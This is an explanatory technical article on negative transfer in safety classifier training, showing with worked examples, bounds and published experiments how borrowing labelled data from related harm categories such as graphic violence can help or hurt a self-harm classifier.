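# When borrowing training data from related harm categories makes safety classifiers worse

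## What borrowing data means and how its effect is measured

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text, an image or a transcript breaks a policy, which is a written account of what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. Companies run safety classifiers around chatbots and on online platforms, and a classifier that checks live traffic is called a monitor. A new policy usually starts with few labelled examples, so the classifier's builders borrow examples already labelled for a related harm. Borrowing often improves the classifier, but sometimes it leaves the classifier worse than if it had been trained on the few original examples alone. Researchers call this loss negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first study of it to 2005.

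### From a policy to labelled examples

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which to act. According to *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a platform may flag the text, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, and acting on harmless text and missing harmful text are often not equally serious errors.

A traditional safety classifier learns its rule from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Any mistake in the labels therefore becomes part of the rule. Some newer models are given the policy in a prompt, but OpenAI found that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform OpenAI's own model of this kind.

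Turning a policy into labels takes a lot of work. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did it for an early moderation system. The team divided undesired content into harm categories, wrote labelling instructions, and met regularly to discuss borderline cases and clarify the instructions. Auditors rechecked samples from each category. The team also split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the examples where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed examples.

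A new policy requires repeating much of this for content that is hard to find. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts, of which 1,750 fell under violence and hate and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. They kept a quarter of the data for evaluation, which left roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training. Random sampling is a slow way to find more, because Markov and colleagues saw self-harm in only about one in 2,500 user prompts (0.04%). Public datasets on self-harm were so hard to find that Markov's team generated its first examples with the language model GPT-3. Class imbalance also makes training harder. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful, and plain fine-tuning worked badly.

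Suppose a team has a new policy against encouraging self-harm. It has 1,000 texts labelled for this target category, 100 of which break the policy. Another team offers 20,000 texts labelled for graphic violence, a category that sounds similar. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives real wording for both categories. The self-harm category covers content that "encourages performing acts of self-harm" or gives instructions for it, while the graphic violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury "in graphic detail". A report from a bombed hospital can therefore be graphic without urging anyone to self-harm, and a calm message urging a reader to hurt themselves may contain no gore. Texts that both encourage self-harm and depict it graphically cause most of the difficulty described below.

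### Four ways to use a borrowed example

The team could add the violent texts as positives, meaning examples that the classifier should flag. Builders do this whenever they merge several harm datasets under one "unsafe" label, as in *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025). The model then learns one broad concept of harm and treats blood and injury as evidence of it. That may help it catch self-harm texts with similar vocabulary, but it will also tend to flag the hospital report, which the policy allows. Flagging related but permitted harms is called overflow. Using datasets with matching label names doesn't prevent the problem, since they can define the same word differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes two hate-speech datasets, one of which counts a tweet as "targeted" only if it attacks an individual, while the other includes attacks on groups.

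The opposite choice is to use the violent texts as negatives, examples that the classifier should pass, so that it learns not to flag gore alone. Such examples are called hard negatives because they lie close to the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier flags and what it passes. Inan and colleagues made them by deleting from the prompt every category that a text violated and changing the text's label to "safe". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, a report on a classifier that answers yes/no questions about content, paired harmful texts with questions about harms that the texts did not contain. They also had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one category while avoiding a neighbouring one. *UnsafeBench* (2024) applied the same idea to images, after checking that each image was acceptable under the substituted categories; without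 such a check, the negative labels could be wrong.

A more cautious team would leave the target label blank, since nobody has checked whether the borrowed texts encourage self-harm. Training then needs a rule for handling blanks. One option is to set the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) to zero for any task without a label, a method that *Multi-task learning on partially labeled datasets via invariant/equivariant semi-supervised learning* (2026) traces to a 2017 system called UberNet. The model then learns nothing directly about self-harm from the borrowed text. Another option is to have a model fill in the blanks. For *GLiGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigned harm categories to the texts already labelled unsafe, and every text labelled safe became "benign" by default. That default is reasonable if "safe" originally meant free of all harms, but not if it meant only "not graphically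 violent".

Finally, graphic violence can stay a separate task, with its own output head or its own prompt. A head is a small final layer that turns the model's internal features into one score. With separate heads, training on the violence labels changes the shared layers but not the self-harm head. The shared layers may learn useful features, or features that suit gore and little else. Markov and colleagues gave each of their eight categories its own head and found less interference than with one final layer producing eight outputs. The newer *Shieldstral* design uses a single output for every category and separates the tasks by the question in the prompt. In a model with two heads, skipping the blanks is equivalent to this fourth method, provided the violence head still trains on the violence labels.

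### When a missing label counts as "safe"

The tempting shortcut is to treat every blank as a negative. According to *Exploring Partial Multi-Label Learning via Integrating Semantic Co-occurrence Knowledge* (2025), early studies often did this by default. To see what goes wrong, let $f$ be the model's score for "this text encourages self-harm". The usual loss is $-\log f$ when the label is yes and $-\log(1-f)$ when it is no. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, set out two rules for a blank:

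- ignore unobserved: the loss is $0$;
- assume negative: the loss is $-\log(1-f)$.

Suppose a borrowed text is graphic and also encourages self-harm, and the model correctly scores it 0.9. The loss would be 0.11 with the true label, but it is 2.30 under "assume negative". Training therefore pushes the score down, and the model learns to miss similar texts, which produces false negatives. Medical imaging has the same problem. The training method in *Comparative evaluation of training strategies using partially labelled datasets* (2026) treats "background" as unknown wherever a lesion type lacks annotation, because it would otherwise penalise the network for finding real lesions.

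A small overlap is enough to matter. If one in 200 of the 20,000 borrowed texts encourages self-harm, that makes 100 texts, as many as the team has correctly labelled. Half of the encouraging texts in the pool would then be labelled "safe". The error rate across the borrowed data would be only 0.5%, and a spot check of 50 texts would probably miss the errors.

Cole and colleagues measured the effect of false negatives on image classification. They started from fully labelled datasets and threw away every label except one positive per image. In one run they kept the true negatives and ignored the hidden positives, and in the other they counted everything hidden as negative. The runs differ only in how they treat the hidden positives, so the gap between their scores is the effect of the false negatives. When they fine-tuned the whole network on COCO, a photo collection with 80 object classes,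 the score was 70.5 in the first run and 64.1 in the second. On the three other datasets, the drop was between 2.0 and 4.9 points.

Ignoring blanks is sometimes worse than assuming they are negative. When the same researchers kept one positive and one true negative per image and ignored the rest, the score on COCO was 59.7, compared with 64.1 for assumed negatives. Most assumed negatives are correct, and there are many of them. Giving them less weight raised the score to 64.8, and smoothing the labels raised it to 66.9. These figures come from 2021 image models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on text, but the trade-off should carry over. The better choice for the self-harm team depends on how many violent texts also encourage self-harm, which the team can estimate by labelling a sample. A language model can help check the labels. Calvi and colleagues used one and removed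 examples where its verdict contradicted the dataset's label.

### Transfer gain and negative transfer

Whether borrowing helped is a question about two training runs. Target-only training uses just the 1,000 texts labelled for the new policy. Pooled training adds the borrowed data. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, write the pooled objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{borrowed}}(\theta)$$

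where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on each task, and $\lambda$ for the weight of the borrowed data. Let $P$ be some measure of performance on the target category, and $A$ the training method. The transfer gain is

$$TG(\lambda, A) = P\big(\theta_A(\text{target}, \text{borrowed}, \lambda)\big) - P\big(\theta(\text{target})\big).$$

Weak negative transfer occurs at a given $\lambda$ if $TG(\lambda, A) < 0$. Strong negative transfer occurs if $\max_{\lambda>0} TG(\lambda, A) < 0$, which means every positive weight causes a loss. As written, the weak definition includes the strong cases, but the useful distinction is whether changing the weight removes the loss. Suppose target-only training scores 0.60, while pooled training scores 0.57 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.63 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The negative transfer at $\lambda = 1$ is weak, and the team should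 keep the borrowed data but lower its weight. Jiang and colleagues found both kinds in image recognition experiments.

The objective averages over each dataset separately, so $\lambda = 1$ gives the two tasks equal weight regardless of dataset size. A team that concatenates 1,000 target texts with 20,000 borrowed ones has in effect chosen $\lambda = 20$. A strong result holds only for the method tested and, in practice, for the weights tried. For example, violent texts that hurt the classifier as positives might still help as checked negatives.

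A fair comparison also requires running the same algorithm with and without the borrowed data, as Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) insist in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Otherwise, a difference between algorithms could be mistaken for an effect of the data. They add that the result depends on how much labelled target data there is. Borrowing can hardly make things worse when there is none, because the baseline is close to guessing, but even a slightly different source can hurt performance when there is plenty.

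### Choosing the measure of performance

The formula leaves $P$ open, and the choice of $P$ can flip the sign of the answer. Suppose the team tests both classifiers on 1,000 fresh texts and gets these invented counts:

| Test texts | Number | Flagged after target-only training | Flagged after pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage self-harm | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Graphic violence, allowed by the policy | 200 | 15 | 85 |
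| Neither | 700 | 30 | 25 |

Recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the classifier flags. It is 80% after target-only training and 90% after pooled training. The false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that the classifier flags, and it rises from 45 of 900 (5%) with target-only training to 110 of 900 (12%) with pooled training. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the policy, and it drops from 80 of 125 (64%) to 90 of 200 (45%). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.71 to 0.60. The same two models therefore give a transfer gain of +10 points in recall and −0.11 in F1. Plain accuracy is nearly useless here, because a classifier that flags nothing would score 90%, higher than the pooled model's 88%.

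The measured effect depends just as much on what is in the test set. Inan and colleagues distinguish "1-vs-all" scoring, which keeps texts from other harm categories as negatives, from "1-vs-benign" scoring, which drops them. They warn that the second can give optimistic results because it removes hard negatives. In the table, dropping the middle row raises F1 to 0.76 for target-only training and 0.84 for pooled training. Pooling then appears to raise F1 by 0.08 instead of lowering it by 0.11, because the score no longer includes the overflow.

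Real systems also trade precision for recall. When Calvi and colleagues added generated examples of neighbouring categories to their public training data, precision on unfamiliar categories fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, while recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0% and F1 rose by 23.3 points. This is probably a good trade for a monitor that sends posts to human reviewers, but it may not be for one that deletes posts automatically.

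All of these numbers depend on the threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random policy-breaking text scores higher than a random permitted one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives roughly the share of policy-breaking texts in the test set, 0.10 in the table, so AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares are not comparable. AUPRC is usually more informative when violations are rare, because AUROC barely reflects the burden of false alarms. At one violation per 1,000 texts, for example, a false positive rate of 5% and recall of 80% mean about 62 false alarms for every violation caught.

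Averaging can hide a loss in one category. A classifier that covers many categories often gets one headline score, and a fall of $d$ in one of $n$ categories lowers a plain mean by only $d/n$, which small gains elsewhere can offset. Markov and colleagues trained one model on about 90,000 public examples and another with 69,000 synthetic examples added. The mean AUPRC over their eight categories rose from about 0.385 to 0.458, and seven categories improved, but graphic violence fell by over two fifths, from 0.165 to 0.093. Pooling all the texts before scoring can hide losses in small categories even more, because each category then counts in proportion to its size. Self-harm made up 89 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in the *Llama Guard* data, so missing every one of them would lower overall recall by only 1.3 points.

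In June 2026, OpenAI published figures for its moderation model from tests run in September 2024. The mean AUPRC over 13 categories is about 0.79, but the category that covers encouraging self-harm scores 0.673, the second lowest.

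## Theory: why the same borrowed examples can help at first and hurt later

Borrowed examples can differ from target examples in two ways. The texts may be different, which researchers call covariate shift. For example, reports from war zones are common in a graphic violence dataset and rare among messages about self-harm. The two policies may also assign different labels to the same text, which is called concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) still divides the problem this way.

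Let $P_S$ be the distribution of the borrowed data (the "source") and $P_T$ that of the target data. Covariate shift means $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$ for some texts $x$. Concept shift, or label disagreement, means $P_S(y \mid x) \neq P_T(y \mid x)$, so the same text has a different chance of receiving the label $y$ in the two datasets.

### Why more data can fix one problem and not the other

Under pure covariate shift, every borrowed label is also correct under the target policy. A war report labelled "does not encourage self-harm" is a true example, even if the monitor rarely receives such texts. A flexible enough model can fit many such examples without misclassifying the target texts. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation that increases the number of borrowed examples from 100 to 10,000. The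 error keeps falling at a test point where the two datasets overlap, while at a point outside the borrowed data it is about the same as with target data alone. However, the simulation uses an estimator designed for covariate shift, and plain pooling is not always this safe.

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained small image networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated pictures of both, which kept their correct labels. Slightly rotated pictures kept helping as more were added. But when the pictures were rotated by 60° or 135°, the network did worse on upright pictures after adding many of them than after adding a few. A plausible explanation is that a small network with few upright examples cannot learn both kinds well. A bigger network or more upright pictures could in principle remove that loss.

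Label disagreement is different, because extra borrowed data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rule.

### Example A: the borrowed labels win the vote

The numbers in this example are invented. Take one kind of text, such as graphic accounts of past self-injury. The target policy labels 10% of them positive because they encourage self-harm, and the graphic violence policy labels 70% positive. The training pool contains 100 target texts and 400 borrowed texts of this kind. A model with a single output, and no way of knowing which policy a label came from, will learn the pooled rate:

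$$\frac{100 \times 0.10 + 400 \times 0.70}{500} = \frac{290}{500} = 58\%.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags every text of this kind, although the target policy allows 90% of them. If these texts make up 5% of traffic, the false positives are 4.5% of all traffic. A model trained only on target data would have passed all of these texts, missing violations equal to 0.5% of traffic.

Whether the model's answer flips depends on the amount of borrowed data. With 100 borrowed texts, the pooled rate is 40% and the model still passes the group. The rate reaches 50% at 200 borrowed texts and about 69% at 4,000, and it keeps rising toward 70% as more are added. More target data would help. With 400 borrowed texts, the model gives the right answer only if it has more than 200 target texts of this kind.

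The team could also give each borrowed text a weight $w$, which makes the pooled rate

$$\frac{10 + 280w}{100 + 400w}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $w > 0.5$. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would also correct the errors on this group, but the classifier would then miss more violations elsewhere. Separate heads or prompts avoid this mechanism because the model can then learn both rates.

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, give the general rule. They define a dataset's "vote" on a kind of text as its frequency there, $p(x)$, times its margin $m(x) = 2P(y=1 \mid x) - 1$, which runs from −1 (never positive) to +1 (always positive). If the target data carry a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the pooled vote is

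$$\alpha\, p_T(x)\, m_T(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_S(x)\, m_S(x).$$

When the target and borrowed votes have opposite signs, the pooled label flips once the borrowed share passes $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the size of the borrowed vote divided by the size of the target vote. In example A, the margin is −0.8 in the target data and +0.4 in the borrowed data. If this kind of text is equally common in both datasets, $r = 0.5$ and the label flips at a borrowed share of two thirds. This matches the direct calculation, in which 400 borrowed texts at half weight count as 200 out of 300.

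How often a kind of text appears in the borrowed data matters as much as how it is labeled. Suppose the borrowed data carry only a third of the total weight, but this kind of text is three times as common in them as in the target data, and the opposing margins are equally strong. The borrowed data then outweigh the target data by 1.5 to 1 on these texts, and the label still flips. A graphic violence dataset is skewed in this way because it is full of the gory texts on which the two policies disagree. Cutting the borrowed share below a quarter would keep the target label in this case, but it would also reduce the influence of the borrowed data on texts where the policies agree and the extra examples help.

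Could a cleverer method get around this by using far more borrowed data? Only up to a point. Chen and Feng studied a simplified class of problems in which the borrowed decision boundary may be tilted away from the target one. They worked out how fast the worst-case error can fall under the best possible method. Up to constants, with $n_T$ target and $n_S$ borrowed examples, the error above the unavoidable minimum is

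$$\left[\, n_T + \frac{n_S\, s^2}{1 + n_S\, \tau^2} \right]^{-1}.$$

Here $s$ is how strongly the borrowed labels point in the target's direction and $\tau$ is the largest tilt allowed. The fraction is roughly the number of target examples that the borrowed data are worth. With invented values of $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, 400 borrowed examples are worth 50 target examples, 20,000 are worth 98, and no amount is worth more than 100. The limit exists because borrowed data cannot resolve the uncertainty about how the two policies relate.

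If the borrowed labels are systematically the reverse of the target labels, weighting the borrowed examples may not help at all. Chen and Feng proved that, for one family of classifiers, every scheme of non-negative weights can do exponentially worse than reversing the borrowed labels. This fits the earlier point that violent texts that hurt as positives might still be useful as negatives once their labels are checked.

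### Example B: less variance, more bias

Example A leaves out the effect of chance in small samples. With 100 target texts of some kind, a team can estimate fairly well what share of such texts violate the policy. With only 10, the estimate can be far off by chance, and this is when borrowing helps most.

In this second invented example, the true rate of violations is $p = 0.10$ under the target policy and $q = 0.15$ under the related one. The team estimates $p$ as the share of positives in the pool. The expected squared error of that estimate has two parts:

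$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{n_S\,(q-p)}{n_T+n_S}\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{n_T\,p(1-p) + n_S\,q(1-q)}{(n_T+n_S)^2}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias is the systematic error that comes from mixing in a different rate. Variance is the scatter that comes from having few examples.

| Target examples | Borrowed examples | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
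| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.009000 | 0.009000 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002066 | 0.001128 | 0.003194 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.000900 | 0.000900 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000021 | 0.000849 | 0.000870 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.000625 | 0.000544 | 0.001169 |

With 10 target examples, pooling cuts the error from 0.0090 to 0.0032. With 100, the same borrowed examples raise it from 0.0009 to 0.0012. The break-even point is about 46 target examples. So a dataset that helped a new classifier can start to hurt it as the team labels more of its own data. OpenAI's moderation team reported that public data hurt at a later stage of its project.

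The amount of borrowed data matters in the same way. For a team with 100 target examples, borrowing 10 helps a little, borrowing about 33 makes no difference, and borrowing more than that hurts.

Down-weighting each borrowed example to about 0.24 of a target example reduces the error with 100 of each to 0.00073, which is lower than with target-only training. The negative transfer is therefore weak in the sense defined earlier. In this simple setting, some small positive weight always helps because the reduction in variance grows in proportion to the borrowed share, while the squared bias grows with the square of that share.

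De Silva and colleagues found in both theory and experiments that adding borrowed examples can first lower the error and then raise it. Their simplest case has two classes of points on a line, with 100 target examples and the borrowed examples shifted to one side. With a shift of 1.6, the error was lowest at 28 borrowed examples. For image networks, the error fell and then rose for several pairs of tasks, including photographs with borrowed sketches. But adding ImageNet pictures to a similar photo collection, CIFAR-10, improved the results throughout, though more slowly than adding real CIFAR-10 pictures would have.

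In one of the harmful pairs, data augmentation and pre-training lowered the error overall, but it still rose as borrowed data grew, even when the training settings were tuned on target examples. Weighting the two datasets separately did stop the rise, and the best target share was close to 1 but never exactly 1. This method requires knowing which examples are borrowed, and the self-harm team has that information.

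We shouldn't expect a small enough weight on borrowed examples to always help large language models. Jiang and colleagues' results came from small image networks from 2022, and they varied with the target. When the target was paintings, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, but when it was quick drawings, every weight they tried hurt.

The roles of bias and variance can also swap. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) studies linear models with more parameters than examples, fitted to match the training data exactly. There, transfer always adds variance, so it helps only when it reduces bias by more. The improvement still grows with the number of borrowed examples up to an optimum, then shrinks. If the difference between the underlying source and target rules is at least as large as the target signal, transfer hurts.

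For ordinary linear models, one can estimate the balance from the data. In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) derived formulas for both kinds of error, with a bias term that depends on the gap between the borrowed and target parameters. Their method plugs estimates of those parameters into the formulas and adds each chunk of borrowed examples only if the estimated transfer gain supports it. On synthetic and real data, it avoided negative transfer and improved on several baselines. A team could try this on a linear classifier built on a language model's frozen features, but the formulas do not cover fine-tuning the whole model.

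### A formal definition of negative transfer

Example B shows why a definition has to fix the target data as well as the borrowed data. Wang and colleagues write $A(D_S, D_T)$ for the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from borrowed data $D_S$ and target data $D_T$, and $R_T$ for its expected loss on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R_T\big(A(D_S, D_T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing, D_T)\big),$$

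where $\varnothing$ means that the algorithm gets no borrowed data. The negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side. It has the opposite sign to transfer gain, so a positive gap is bad.

Negative transfer could never happen if its definition compared the best possible algorithm with borrowed data to the best possible algorithm without it, because an algorithm given the borrowed data can ignore it.

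Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the gap without labelled target data. This matters for a team that wants to borrow examples because it has almost no labelled target data of its own.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the gap changes as target labels accumulate. They used product photos from Amazon as the borrowed data and photos from an SLR camera as the target, with a method that trains the network to represent both collections similarly. To make the borrowed data worse, they distorted about 30% of the images and gave about 30% of them random labels. Borrowing improved accuracy by 37.3 points when no target training images had labels, but by only 4.4 points when 10% did. It reduced accuracy by 6.5 points when 30% of the target training images had labels, and by 12.1 points when 50% did.

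Another pair of their results separates the effect of bad labels from that of unfamiliar images. The borrowed images came from a webcam, and 30% of the target training images had labels. When the researchers distorted 90% of the borrowed images and randomised 90% of the labels, borrowing lowered performance by 8.2 points. When they distorted every image but kept the labels, borrowing raised performance by 6.5 points. The webcam and SLR collections are unusually similar to begin with, so this does not prove that covariate shift is harmless. Random labels are also a milder problem than two policies that disagree systematically, because random errors weaken the right answer without favouring a particular wrong one.

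### What the Ben-David bound says

The best-known theoretical result on mixing borrowed and target data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier $\hat h$, chosen from some class $H$ of possible classifiers to minimise

$$\alpha \times (\text{error on target examples}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{error on borrowed examples}).$$

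In terms of the weight $\lambda$ used for pooled training earlier, $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error $\varepsilon_T$ of this classifier on the target task satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_S}}\;\sqrt{2d\log(2(n+1)) + 2\log\tfrac{8}{\delta}} \;+\; 2(1-\alpha)\,G,$$

$$G = \tfrac12\, \hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(8/\delta)}{m'}} + J,$$

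where $n = n_T + n_S$. The parts are as follows:

- $\varepsilon_T(h_T^*)$ is the target error of the best classifier in the class, which no amount of data can improve on.
- The term with the two square roots is the cost of having a limited sample. It grows with $d$, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures covariate shift. It asks how much more often two classifiers from the class can disagree with each other on one collection of texts than on the other. It needs no labels, and the square root next to it allows for estimating it from $m'$ unlabelled texts of each kind.
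- $J$ (written $\lambda$ in the original) is the smallest total error, borrowed plus target, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is large when the two policies disagree about the same texts.

$J$ does not depend on sample size, so collecting more examples does not reduce it. In example A, a classifier that passes the whole group is wrong on 10% of the group's target texts and 70% of its borrowed ones, and flagging the whole group is worse. If the group is 5% of both datasets, it adds 0.04 to $J$. The team can shrink the penalty only by raising $\alpha$, which means relying less on the borrowed data.

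The bound predicts that borrowed data stop being worth using once the team has about $d/G^2$ target examples, where $G$ is the total gap between the datasets. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with $d = 1{,}601$ and $G = 0.715$, values chosen to resemble their experiments on product reviews, which put the cutoff at about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that point, the bound is lowest when the team ignores the borrowed data, even if the supply is infinite.

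For the self-harm team's 1,000 target and 20,000 borrowed texts, the formula gives a best $\alpha$ of about 0.19, so each borrowed text should count for about a fifth of a target text. With 3,000 target texts, it should count for about a fiftieth. Borrowed texts probably should count for less as target texts increase, but the team shouldn't use these specific weights because the values of $d$ and $G$ come from another problem.

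### What the bound cannot tell a practitioner

The bound can't be used to predict how well a real classifier will do. For the same 1,000 and 20,000 texts, with $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is about 6, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a higher bound after pooling does not show that the classifier got worse.

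The bound can also miss the main effect. De Silva and colleagues computed it for their example with points on a line, where the true error falls and then rises. The bound did not show this dip, although its shape was closer to that of the true error when the shift between the datasets was large. The bound also implies that distant data should be ignored completely, which is in some tension with their finding that giving it a tiny weight still helped. The two can both be true, because the bound covers the worst case and their experiments covered only a handful of image tasks.

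The evidence for the bound is that the weights it gives can work well. Ben-David and colleagues borrowed reviews of books, DVDs and other products to train sentiment classifiers for clothing reviews. The $\alpha$ that minimised a simplified version of the bound, which left out $J$, also gave low test error, and the best $\alpha$ rose as the amount of target data grew. Leaving out $J$ is reasonable for product reviews, since "a complete waste of my time" is a complaint in any category, but two safety policies may differ on purpose, and $J$ is then the term that matters.

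Estimating $J$ requires target labels, and a team with enough of them to do it accurately would have little need to borrow. Measuring label disagreement directly is also difficult. An earlier bound in the same paper by Ben-David and colleagues includes the average difference between the two labelling rules. Chen and Xia point out that this average is undefined if some target texts have no counterpart in the borrowed data, because those data do not show how their rule would label such texts. They instead match nearby borrowed and target examples and compare their labels, which gives a quantity they can estimate. Safety teams can measure disagreement more simply because both of their labelling rules are written policies, which the general theory does not assume. Annotators can apply the two policies to the same sample of texts, as in a relabelling audit.

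## Experiments that train harm categories jointly and separately

In theory, borrowed data can help or hurt, and only experiments can show how often each happens with real harm categories. Several research groups have trained a classifier on one category alone and then again with related categories added. Adding them usually helps on average, and many of the reported losses are too small to distinguish from chance.

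### Three Spanish detectors, trained alone and together

In *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023) trained detectors for sexism, toxic language and hate speech on three Spanish datasets. EXIST-2021 covers sexism in social media posts, DETOXIS-2021 covers toxicity in comments on immigration news, and HatEval-2019 covers hate speech against immigrants and women. The sexism and toxicity training sets each contain about 3,500 texts.

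Every detector used BETO, a Spanish version of the language model BERT with about 110 million parameters. Models trained only on the target category had one output head. Models trained on pooled data had one head per category on top of a shared encoder, so borrowed texts could affect the target category only through the encoder.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers merged all the data for each task and used five-fold cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of the data, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been tested on. In the second, they used each dataset's official training and test split. The table gives the transfer gain in each dataset's own measure: accuracy for sexism, F1 for toxicity, and macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each class) for hate speech.

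| Target category | Trained together with | Gain in cross-validation | Gain on the official split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Toxicity | −0.001 | −0.014 |
| Sexism | Hate speech | +0.002 | −0.005 |
| Sexism | Both | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Toxicity | Sexism | −0.012 | +0.019 |
| Toxicity | Hate speech | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Toxicity | Both | −0.006 | +0.009 |
| Hate speech | Sexism | −0.003 | +0.014 |
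| Hate speech | Toxicity | −0.005 | +0.013 |
| Hate speech | Both | −0.004 | +0.009 |

In cross-validation, joint training lowered the toxicity score from 0.640 to 0.628–0.634 and the hate speech score from 0.846 to 0.841–0.843. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues attribute these drops to negative transfer. But on the official split, the hate speech score rose from 0.764 to 0.773–0.778. In seven of the nine rows, the change in score has a different sign in the two experiments.

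We shouldn't read much into either column, because every gain in the table is smaller than the margin of error on the corresponding target-only score. For toxicity, the 95% interval is ±0.014 in cross-validation and ±0.032 on the official split. For hate speech, it is ±0.009 and ±0.021. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, and comparing their answers text by text would be a more sensitive test. The intervals may also be too narrow. Their widths match the standard formula for a proportion at the number of texts tested, which accounts for random variation in the choice of test texts but not in training, such as the random starting weights.

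The same researchers proposed two remedies, both of which give the shared part of the model an input that identifies the current task. One adds a short description, such as "Sexism detection", to the text before it enters the encoder. The other, called task embedding, adds a small block of layers between the encoder and the heads. The block receives the encoder's output and a vector with a 1 in the position of the current task and 0 elsewhere, so it can transform the same text differently for each task.

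In cross-validation, task embedding raised the hate speech score from 0.846 to as much as 0.992. The higher score is hard to believe because it would mean almost perfect agreement with human labels on a subjective question. Task embedding improved the sexism and toxicity scores by less than 0.02 over target-only training. On the official split, it scored between 0.786 and 0.789 on hate speech, a gain of about 0.02 with overlapping intervals.

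The cause of the jump is unclear. Near-identical tweets in different folds would inflate the scores, but they should have inflated the target-only score too. The researchers kept the best-scoring training epoch and settings and describe no separate validation set. If they chose on the test data, every score is somewhat too high, and task embedding may have benefited more because it had an extra setting to tune. This could account for a gain of 0.02 but probably not one of 0.146. For toxicity on the official split, neither remedy beat plain pooling with sexism, which scored 0.639.

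### One model for 36 datasets

A much larger experiment supports pooling. *From Specialization to Generalization*, published in August 2026, describes HIPPO, a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 36 English hate-speech datasets containing about 650,000 examples. The developers turned each dataset into questions and answers, typically asking whether a text should be classified as hateful, and kept its original labels. For comparison, they trained a separate model on each of the nine datasets used for testing.

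HIPPO scored higher than separate training on 14 of the 17 test tasks, with an average of 70.3 against 68.0. It scored lower on the three tasks below. The last column shows how much the pooled score varied when the developers repeated the training with other base models of similar size.

| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | Separate | Pooled | Pooled, four base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
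| EDOS-A | Decide whether a post is sexist | 13,998 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 83.5–84.6 |
| HASOC19-A | Decide whether a post is hateful or offensive | 5,817 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 74.5–78.1 |
| ParaDetox | Rewrite a toxic text in neutral language | 11,927 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 64.8–69.4 |

ParaDetox is not a classification task, and its loss of 0.4 is far smaller than the effect of changing the base model. Each of the other two tasks is the broad yes-or-no question that comes first in its dataset. In both datasets, pooling improved results on the follow-up questions about the type of sexism or hate.

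Five of the test datasets have opening and follow-up questions that the developers scored separately. Pooling improved scores on all eight follow-up questions, by almost 4 points on average, while the average gain on the five opening questions was about 1 point. The follow-up questions apply only to texts already labelled as hateful or sexist, so they have fewer training examples. The theory predicts that borrowing helps most when target data are scarce.

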